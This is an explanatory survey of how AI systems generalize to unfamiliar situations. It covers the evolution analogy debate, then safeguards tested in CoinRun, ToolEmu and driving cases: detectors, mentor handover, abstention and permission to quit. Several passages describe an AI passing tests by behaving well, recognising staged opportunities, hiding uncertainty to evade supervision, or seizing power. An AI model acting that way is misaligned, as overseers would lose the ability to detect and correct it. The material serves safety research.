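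Defenders of the comparison reply that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because it comes after a dangerous and exhausting pregnancy. They also point to sperm banks. A man who donates regularly can have hundreds of children with almost no effort or expense, but very few men try. One can answer that selection couldn't favour donating sperm before sperm banks existed. But the same situation worries AI researchers, because training can't reward the right response to an option that doesn't exist yet.

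A drive can also persist while the behaviour it causes changes completely. Curiosity once led people to try unfamiliar plants, and later to build rockets. Fear of death and care for others led people to eradicate smallpox, though for most of history nobody could eradicate any disease. People in the distant past would probably have approved, which is a reason for optimism, but they would not have predicted it.

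The objection is therefore strong against the claim that training produces aims unrelated to what it rewarded, but weaker against the claim that familiar aims can have unfamiliar consequences. An engineer who knew only that an AI's drives would persist would still have to work out what those drives would lead to when the AI had new options.

### Two ways of passing on what is learned

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human abilities grew suddenly for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. In most species, animals pass on their genes but not what they learn. Culture let people pass on some of what they learned as well.

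Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Genes change only once in that time. If people pass on just one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. Pope argues that AI developers can't get a similar speedup, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model and don't discard what it learns after every step.

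Since 2023, some models have begun to write long chains of reasoning between updates, which makes their training a little more like learning within a lifetime. But these models don't start from scratch each time, as a newborn animal largely does.

Pope also denies that modern people are a system trained in one environment and then used in another, because a child who grows up with ice cream learns to like it by eating it. Pope would compare ancestral and modern people to two separate training runs on different data. This describes well how a person acquires a particular taste. But the brain's inherited tendency to find sugar rewarding evolved in the ancestral environment, so people can still illustrate how a reward stops serving its original purpose. The CoinRun agents are a clearer example of failure after training, because they were no longer learning when the coin moved.

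Pope thinks AI abilities could still grow rapidly if AI systems contribute to AI research or seek out new training data for themselves. He expects most methods for making models behave well to keep working through such changes with ordinary engineering work, and suggests checking this now. He lists eight of these methods and eleven recent advances in ability, giving 88 pairs to test. Testing them would be more informative than further argument about evolution, though today's advances may be poor stand-ins for much larger ones.

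The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that selection could not have made people care about genetic fitness directly, because they lacked the concept until recently. Language models, by contrast, learn what honesty and helpfulness mean early in training, from human writing. Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand honesty without caring about it, but thinks that early understanding makes training more likely to produce a system that does care.

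Developers can also look for problems that nobody looked for in our ancestors. Carlsmith thinks suitable tests would have shown, even in the ancestral environment, that people did not value reproduction for its own sake. For example, an experimenter could have offered them sex that could not lead to children.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes comparing training to animal breeding, in which people choose the traits they want. This analogy is more reassuring than natural selection because breeders can watch the results and change course. But bred behavior can still go wrong in unfamiliar situations, as when a collie from a long line of good sheepdogs chases bicycles.

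### Strange behaviour and catastrophic behaviour

Carlsmith mainly objects that the book moves too quickly from imperfect behaviour to catastrophe. An image classifier may recognise cats by odd features and still label nearly every new photograph correctly. Similarly, an AI might have learned a concept slightly different from honesty, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty". The two could differ in some strange cases and still agree in all the cases that matter.

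How much a flaw in a concept matters depends on how the AI uses the concept. Suppose the AI's idea of honesty is wrong about 1% of possible plans. If it proposes a few ordinary plans and uses the idea to reject dishonest ones, it will seldom make a mistake. If it searches a million plans for the one that scores highest, it may well choose one of the 10,000 that it misjudges. Carlsmith therefore wants AI systems that follow instructions and reject harmful actions, not systems that we would trust to pursue their preferred long-term outcome without limit.

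This doesn't remove the problem, because many useful tasks involve pursuing a long-term result. An AI told to make money over ten years has a reason to look for ways around its rules. Even if it will not lie, it may find a harmful plan that doesn't require lying.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in online material that Carlsmith quotes, that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations radically unlike its training, because greater intelligence would give it more options. Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote the essay, finds this plausible but not inevitable, because developers could increase an AI's intelligence while it has no harmful options, then train and test it at its new level. He still calls it "extremely scary" to rely on powerful systems with motives that nobody understands.

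### How much the comparison can show

In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, the pessimist offers human evolution as empirical evidence. The optimist complains that she wanted evidence about AI, such as research on which of the possible solutions a training method finds.

If natural selection counts as a kind of training, the single case of human evolution is enough to refute the claim that strong training for a result always produces a mind that wants that result. The comparison can also suggest experiments like the ones with CoinRun.

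It can't provide a probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI systems will by default pursue harmful aims outside their training. If they consider the human case twice as likely in a world where that is true, their estimate should rise to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 2}{0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 18\%.$$

If they agree with Pope that the mechanisms have too little in common, the human case is equally likely either way, so the estimate stays at 10%. Nobody knows how to measure this factor, and the initial 10% also needs a separate basis.

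The comparison therefore supports the conclusion that an AI's behaviour may change by an unknown amount in a new setting, but the stronger conclusion that it will change catastrophically by default needs evidence about AI training. Carlsmith adds that people who learn from cases where models behave badly in new situations should also learn from cases where models behave well.

### From safe tests to dangerous options

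Even a modest risk is serious because developers can't safely test whether an AI would take an opportunity to do irreversible harm, since a real test would have to include the opportunity. This premise doesn't depend on evolution. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls a situation a "dangerous input" if it gives the AI a genuine chance to escape human control, and he wants developers to learn from safe inputs how the AI will behave on dangerous ones. If they predict this wrongly and permanently lose control, the time needed for correction ($t_c$ in the first section) is infinite.

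People sometimes get unfamiliar cases right the first time. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not kill him if given the chance, even though the friend has never had one, and engineers landed people on the moon.

His example of an easy case involves an AI that has never encountered fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. The AI can press a button that would give it more computing power, which would help with almost any task, but its developers train it not to. They also exclude fans of several other teams from the training, then check that the AI leaves the button alone when it encounters them. If it does, they have good reason to expect that it will also leave the button alone when it encounters Dolphins fans.

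The test works because one group of fans is much like another, but the shift from safe to dangerous inputs may be unlike any that developers can practise on. If an AI passes 1,000 independent safe tests, developers can be 95% confident that it fails less than 0.3% of the time in situations drawn from the same distribution. They can't apply that limit to situations where the AI could seize power. Even a failure rate of 0.1% would be too high if the AI had 1,000 independent opportunities to seize power, since the chance of at least one failure would be 63%.

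Carlsmith lists several further difficulties. People may be unable to judge whether an AI's complicated work is honest, and an AI may behave well in order to pass a test. More capable systems are also harder to test safely, because one skilled enough at hacking may be dangerous to run on ordinary computers. Developers could stage a false opportunity, but a very capable AI might recognise it, and some real opportunities would depend on technology that nobody can yet imitate.

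He advises against increasing an AI's abilities at the same time as giving it dangerous options. It is easier to predict whether a kind and honest person would rob you than whether they would do so after taking a drug that made them far more intelligent. He also thinks developers need to get only one step right at a time, because each generation of trustworthy AI could help with the next. But he doubts that anyone can foresee every new problem, even when the AI isn't trying to deceive them.

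The premise applies only once a system has such options. A chatbot that gives bad advice can do serious harm, but its developers can usually still correct it. How soon the problem arises therefore depends on both how capable AI systems are and what people allow them to do.

### Human safety problems

Carlsmith notes that the same doubts would apply to a person who suddenly received the power to take over the world. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argues more generally that researchers should not assume that people are safe. Issawiki's *Human safety problem* defines a human safety problem as the human counterpart of an AI safety problem and lists distributional shift as an example. It quotes a suggestion to "think of the human as a really badly designed AI", one that has passed tests only on a very narrow range of inputs.

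This matters even if an AI does exactly what people want. Suppose it offers them a way to edit their own desires or copy their minds. To decide whether to accept, they would have to rely on moral intuitions from a world where neither was possible. The AI could follow their instructions perfectly and still help them do something they would have rejected after more thought.

Power may be another unfamiliar condition. Issawiki also quotes the suggestion that people are friendly largely because they need to cooperate with others of similar power. If so, an AI that faithfully imitated ordinary human friendliness could still become unfriendly as it gained power.

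These arguments are mostly conceptual. Studies of pilots and of pellagra show that people in unfamiliar conditions make mistakes about how to get what they want, but the pilots wanted to land safely and the patients wanted to be well. Showing that someone's values have failed is much harder, because no crash or symptom reveals the mistake and people disagree about which values are right. People revise their values through argument and experience, but the movement to abolish slavery took generations, and a new technology could require a decision within months.

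## Tests of safeguards for unfamiliar situations

Engineers would like AI systems to be cautious in unfamiliar situations, much as people who doubt their judgement about a new technology can wait or ask someone who knows more. Engineers can train a system on a wider range of situations, so that fewer are unfamiliar, and build detectors to flag the rest. When a situation is flagged, the system can stop, ask for help or try to adapt. Operators can also limit where the system is used.

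A safeguard that works in an experiment can still act too late in real use. It may also rely on help that runs out when every copy of a system encounters the same shift at once, as when Waymo's cars overloaded their support staff. A safeguard that stops the system helps only where stopping is safe.

### Wider training

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut cites a test of more varied training data by Kärkkäinen and Joo (2021). Face classifiers trained on data with too large a share of white faces performed poorly on other faces. Models of the same design trained on a racially balanced dataset performed better overall and more evenly across groups.

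Wider training takes effect before anyone uses the system, benefits every copy and raises no alarms for people to answer. But engineers have to know what to add, as the researchers did when they varied the coin's position in *Goal Misgeneralization*. In 2018 a self-driving test car hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, partly because it could not identify someone crossing the street away from a crosswalk. People cross this way every day, so examples would have been easy to collect. Plaut adds that the world keeps changing, so some situations don't exist yet during training.

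### Confidence thresholds and distances

A classifier or agent usually gives each option a probability. A confidence threshold raises an alarm when the highest of these probabilities falls below a chosen value. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) recorded an agent's highest probability at every step in familiar training levels and used percentiles of these records as thresholds. With the 20th percentile as the threshold, the agent raises an alarm on 20% of familiar steps, and on more than 20% of unfamiliar steps if it is less confident there.

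The probabilities don't have to be accurate for this to work. Plaut, Khanh and Trinh (2025) tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. As in earlier work, models fine-tuned for chat were poorly calibrated, while models without this fine-tuning were well calibrated. In both groups, however, answers with a higher top probability were more likely to be right, and this link was stronger in more capable models. If a model assigns 90% to every right answer it gives and 80% to every wrong one, it is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 85% catches all its errors. Someone first has to find that threshold using questions with known answers, and a shift in the inputs can change which threshold works.

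*ATLAS* (2026) tests a distance-based detector on a program that plans actions from camera pictures. The detector stores numerical summaries of 1,500 training frames and scores a new frame by how far it is from the 50 nearest ones. A good detector should give higher scores to episodes in which the plan fails. In three reported results, failed episodes scored higher than successful ones in 75%, 64% and 69% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

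A reference detector that used the true state of the environment did about as well. Many of the failures therefore probably had causes other than unfamiliarity, and a better measure of distance would not have caught them.

Deep SVDD, a more elaborate method, trains a neural network to map familiar inputs close to a single point. It then flags any input that lands far from that point.

### The cost of false alarms

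Suppose a hospital program reads 10,000 scans a day, of which ten are unfamiliar. A detector flags 90% of the unfamiliar scans and 5% of the familiar ones. Staff have to check about 509 flagged scans to find nine unfamiliar ones, so fewer than 2% of the alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%. A detector strict enough to achieve this would usually miss more of the unfamiliar scans.

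Now suppose the hospital replaces its scanners and half of the day's scans are unfamiliar. The detector raises 4,750 alarms, and 95% of them are correct. The safeguard as a whole still fails, because the staff, who could handle 509 alarms, don't have time to check them all.

An agent has more chances to raise a false alarm because it checks at every step. If the false-alarm rate is 1% per step, a 200-step task has an 87% chance of at least one.

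### CoinRun agents that could ask for help

Fang's theorems imply that no detector can suit every kind of unfamiliar input, so researchers have to test detectors on the failures they care about. Trinh and colleagues used CoinRun, where agents trained with the coin at the right-hand end of the level ignore it when it is elsewhere. At each step, the agent could ask for help and receive the action of a mentor, a second agent trained on the new levels. The researchers tested methods of deciding when to ask, running each on 1,000 levels and comparing them at equal rates of asking.

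Every method did better than never asking for help. But the agents with confidence thresholds mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after they had passed the coin, and rarely when they met the coin in an unusual place. In the new levels, agents with a threshold at a given percentile asked for help on almost exactly that percentage of steps. This suggests that they were, on the whole, as confident in the new levels as in the old ones.

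Deep SVDD did only slightly better than the confidence thresholds when it used the game's images, but clearly better when it used the agent's internal activations. But an agent that asked at random, with the same probability at every step, also clearly beat the confidence thresholds and roughly matched Deep SVDD.

Trinh and colleagues trained two rules directly on the new levels, which engineers usually cannot do, to find out how much better a rule could perform. Both did much better than every other method. The rule that used the images triggered requests for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule that used the agent's activations triggered them on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, usually near ledges.

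The activations therefore seem to contain no information about the coin. In training, the agent could win without detecting it. No detector that relies on those activations can flag a coin in the wrong place.

In a follow-up by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026), the mentor now keeps control for the rest of the level after a request, because in high-stakes work someone should take over whenever there is serious doubt. According to Plaut, two simple methods did best: a threshold on the highest probability, and asking at random at each step. Deep SVDD and an ensemble method did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask.

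Confidence thresholds went from doing worse than asking at random to being one of the two best methods. The longer handover may explain this, since a mentor called late, at the wall, can now go back for the coin.

Asking for help at random works better than it sounds because the agent is more likely to ask when a task takes unusually long. An agent with a 1% chance of asking at each step has a 39% chance of asking in a level that takes 50 steps and an 87% chance in one that takes 200. Agents that get the coin quickly seldom ask, while those stuck at the wall almost always do eventually.

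This is safe only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun. Plaut calls all the methods moderately successful at best, and suggests a version of the game in which the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal. In that version, an agent that asks only after a long delay would often die before asking.

### Asking for help in other environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods of deciding when to ask an expert to take over. The 19 test environments included grid mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. The score included a penalty for each step under the expert's control, which the researchers varied because some experts are more expensive than others. No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random again did surprisingly well, and simple confidence scores clearly beat Deep SVDD in ten environments.

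An engineer without access to the new environment also has to choose the threshold in advance. Danesh and colleagues did this by simulating the situation in the old environment. They trained a weaker copy of the agent on a limited number of tasks to stand in for the struggling agent, and used the fully trained agent as the expert. They then picked the threshold that worked best in this simulation. Methods chosen this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments.

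The copy used in the rehearsal has to be weak to the right degree, so the engineer must know roughly how badly the real agent will perform after the shift. The researchers left out environments where they could not build such a copy, which probably makes the method look more reliable than it is.

In ten environments, a rule trained directly on the new tasks did much better than any existing method. Danesh and colleagues attribute the gap to the simplicity of the existing rules, most of which compare a single number with a threshold. The experts in their tests were programs that answered immediately, which a busy person may not do.

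### Learning from a mentor without a fatal mistake

Most learning methods try actions and keep the ones that work. Suppose an agent has two buttons it has never pressed, one leading to a permanently good outcome and the other to a permanently bad one. Whatever rule the agent follows, it has at least a 50% chance of pressing the bad button in one of the two possible arrangements. Trial and error therefore cannot guarantee safety when a mistake is permanent.

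Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the agent ask a mentor, who shows it what to do. They write $\mu_t$ for the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened before. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe over all $T$ steps is the product

$$\mu_1 \times \mu_2 \times \cdots \times \mu_T.$$

Even a tiny risk at each step therefore adds up over a long run. Standard learning theory uses a weaker criterion, usually only that the average loss per step falls to zero. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps does well by that criterion, but if the mistakes are fatal, the first one ends the run.

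The guarantee rests on three main assumptions:

- **A consistent mentor.** The mentor follows a fixed rule and answers whenever the agent asks. The rule doesn't have to be perfect.
- **Local generalization.** An action that the mentor recommends for one input is almost as good for a similar input. The added risk is at most $L$ times the distance between the two inputs, for some constant $L$.
- **A learnable rule.** The mentor's rule belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are not fatal.

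The agent mostly follows a standard learning method, but asks the mentor when the current input is too unlike those it already knows. It never needs to see how close it came to catastrophe. As the number of steps grows, the gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's shrinks to zero, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks.

A small example shows why similarity alone is not enough. Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and $L$ is 0.05. To add at most 1% to its total risk over 1,000 steps, the agent can add 0.00001 per step, so it needs the mentor's answer for an input within 0.0002 of each new one. Covering the whole range that finely takes 2,500 answers, so the agent would have to ask on most of its 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues prove more generally that, without the third assumption, any method that asks rarely is almost certain to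 cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

Now suppose the agent also knows that the mentor brakes above some cutoff and drives on below it. The agent has to ask only when an input lies between the highest number at which the mentor drove on and the lowest at which the mentor braked. If inputs are spread evenly and the cutoff is in the middle, the agent asks about 14 times in the first 1,000 steps and about five more times in the next 9,000. It never acts differently from the mentor. Real mentors seldom follow such a simple rule, and the theorem covers much more complicated ones.

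The hardest condition to meet in practice is that the algorithm must measure similarity perfectly. The detectors in CoinRun missed a change that any human player would notice. Plaut gives the example of spots on an X-ray, where spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would treat a dangerous spot as a safe one.

The theorem also concerns a single agent. If a shift makes 10,000 copies of the agent unsure at once and each asks 14 questions, the mentor receives 140,000. Sharing answers between the copies would cut this number, but only after the first answers arrive.

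An agent with harmful aims might hide its uncertainty to avoid supervision. Plaut acknowledges this and intends the method as part of training that makes an agent unsure of its true objective, so that it has a reason to ask. The method is not meant to catch an agent that already works against its developers.

Plaut also suggests that agents could learn from close calls. When a car passes within inches of another, it does no damage, but its engineers learn about the danger, much as the crocodiles learned about toads from baits that nauseated them without killing them. Nobody has yet worked out how to fit this into the theory, because a close call and a crash can be almost identical but have very different outcomes.

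### Abstaining when nobody can help

A mentor may be unavailable or too slow. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can either carry out its task or abstain by taking a safe fallback action that always earns zero. The task earns a positive reward on familiar inputs but may go very badly on unfamiliar ones. When the agent abstains, it doesn't find out what the task would have earned, so an agent that always abstains learns nothing.

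The theory requires rewards to change gradually as inputs become less familiar. Suppose the task gives a reward of 1 on a fully familiar input, and the reward can change by at most 0.5 per unit of distance from that input. At a distance of up to 2, the reward cannot be negative. At a distance of 4 it could be as low as −1, and at a distance of 20 as low as −9.

The algorithm divides the possible inputs into small regions. It tries the task in nearby regions until it has enough evidence that the reward there is negative, and always abstains in distant ones. The size of the area it explores depends on how long it will run. Over a million steps, for example, an agent can accept a few losses of 1 to find out whether a region is worth entering.

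Liaw and Plaut prove that the agent's average shortfall relative to the best possible policy falls to zero. This is weaker than the guarantee with a mentor, because the total loss can keep growing. The proof also assumes that inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, so it covers a single shift but not an environment that keeps changing.

The value of zero for abstaining matters just as much. A program that sorts photographs can decline to answer with little harm, but a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may kill the patient.

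### Permission to quit

Language-model agents can already abandon a task but may not treat this as an option. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether telling agents that they can quit makes them safer. They gave 12 models 144 tasks involving software tools in a simulation called ToolEmu. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and from 0 to 3 for helpfulness.

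Each agent did the tasks with standard instructions and with two kinds of addition. The short one said only that the agent could quit at any time. The detailed one said that it must quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Plaut reports these average changes from the standard instructions:

| Added instruction | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
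| Permission to quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| Detailed rules on when to quit | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The Gemini, Claude and GPT models gained more safety, 0.64 points on average, though some also lost more helpfulness. The method needs almost no extra resources, and it can work before harm occurs because the agent considers the risk before acting.

The experiment doesn't show that quitting itself caused the difference, because the detailed rules also include an instruction to think about safety, and no comparison prompt did this without mentioning quitting. The results come from one benchmark, and a language model that scores safety can miss some kinds of problems.

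Quitting can also cause harm. An agent that withdraws money from one account and quits before depositing it in another leaves the customer worse off than if it had never started. If a faulty update makes thousands of agents quit at once, the people who depend on them may have no other way to get the work done.

### Adapting during use

Some systems can neither stop nor wait for an answer. Test-time adaptation changes a model while it is in use, usually without any correct answers from the new conditions. One method, entropy minimization, adjusts the model so that its predictions become more certain. With two classes and a probability $p$ for the first, the entropy is

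$$H = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

It is 0.69 when the model is evenly split and zero when it is certain.

Suppose a classifier distinguishes cars from pedestrians, and $z$ is the score for "car" minus the score for "pedestrian". In daylight, $z$ is 2 for a typical car and −2 for a typical pedestrian. At dusk, every $z$ rises by 1, so a typical car is at 3 and a typical pedestrian at −1. The model now mistakes some less typical pedestrians for cars. Engineers let the model adjust only the offset shared by all values of $z$.

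Reducing the entropy on each image moves the offset by an amount proportional to $z\,p(1-p)$. A typical car raises it by 0.14 and a typical pedestrian lowers it by 0.20. On a street with equal numbers of both, the downward effect is stronger, so the offset shrinks back to zero and the model recovers without being given any correct answers.

On a road with nine cars for every pedestrian, the nine cars together push the offset up by about 1.22, while the pedestrian still pushes it down by only 0.20, so the offset grows. Once it passes 2, the model labels typical pedestrians as cars, and every image then pushes the offset in the same direction. Eventually the model labels everything a car with near certainty. Its entropy is then almost zero, which counts as complete success by the measure the adaptation uses. Engineers can limit the damage by resetting the model at intervals, but this also erases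 the useful changes.

*Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) describes a more cautious design for agents that act on camera images. The design leaves the main controller unchanged and adds a separately trained "local expert" for each known kind of shift. If the agent recognises one of these shifts, the matching expert adds a correction to the controller's action. Otherwise the controller acts alone. This protects good behaviour in familiar conditions, but a new kind of shift gets no correction until somebody trains an expert for it.

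In tests, agents have had some success adapting without rewards. The ACE agent in *CoinRun* kept learning after the coin had moved, and got the coin in 71.7% of 50,000 further levels, a 16.2% improvement over the paper's baseline. However, it learned in a game where mistakes did no harm.

Adaptation also creates a problem for large fleets. Copies that all learn from the same skewed data can collapse at the same time, but letting each copy learn separately soon produces thousands of different, untested models.

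### Limits on where a system operates

Operators can keep a system away from situations it may not handle by using it only within its operational design domain. This is a description of the conditions in which the system should work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Hodge and colleagues explain that engineers make their case for a system's safety within this domain. Their evidence does not show that the system is safe outside it.

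A limit of this kind can prevent harm without any detector in the car. For example, a car that never uses freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane. But some boundaries are hard to recognise, and Waymo's weather restrictions did not stop its cars from driving into floodwater in Atlanta a month later. Engineers may also have collected too little data on some situations inside the domain. Such a limit cannot protect a car designed to drive anywhere, because no conditions are off limits to it.

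A system that leaves the domain it was designed for needs a safe way to end its task. For a driverless car, this minimal-risk stop may mean pulling onto the shoulder instead of braking in its lane. A car that slows evenly from 30 metres per second and takes eight seconds to pull over and stop covers 120 metres. If it detects a flood only 80 metres ahead, it reaches the water before it stops. It can brake harder, but then the car behind may hit it.

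The safest place to stop also depends on what other vehicles do. A shoulder with room for one car may not have room for fifty, and an aircraft in flight has nowhere to stop. Engineers therefore have to plan a safe response for each task and test it with many copies of the system running at once.

Staged release limits how many copies of a system can do harm before anyone notices a fault, but faults take longer to find. Suppose a company has 5,000 cars that each make 20 trips a day, and an update causes a dangerous error on one trip in 10,000. If every car gets the update, the company can expect ten errors on the first day. If only 50 cars get the update, the company can expect about three errors in a month, with a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

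Testing an update on 50 cars before installing it on all 5,000 protects people much better from a change in the software than from a change in the world. Once all the cars have the update, a power cut or a storm can still affect every car on the same day. And if the 50 test cars all drive in Phoenix, they will not reveal an error that occurs only in snow, however long the trial lasts.
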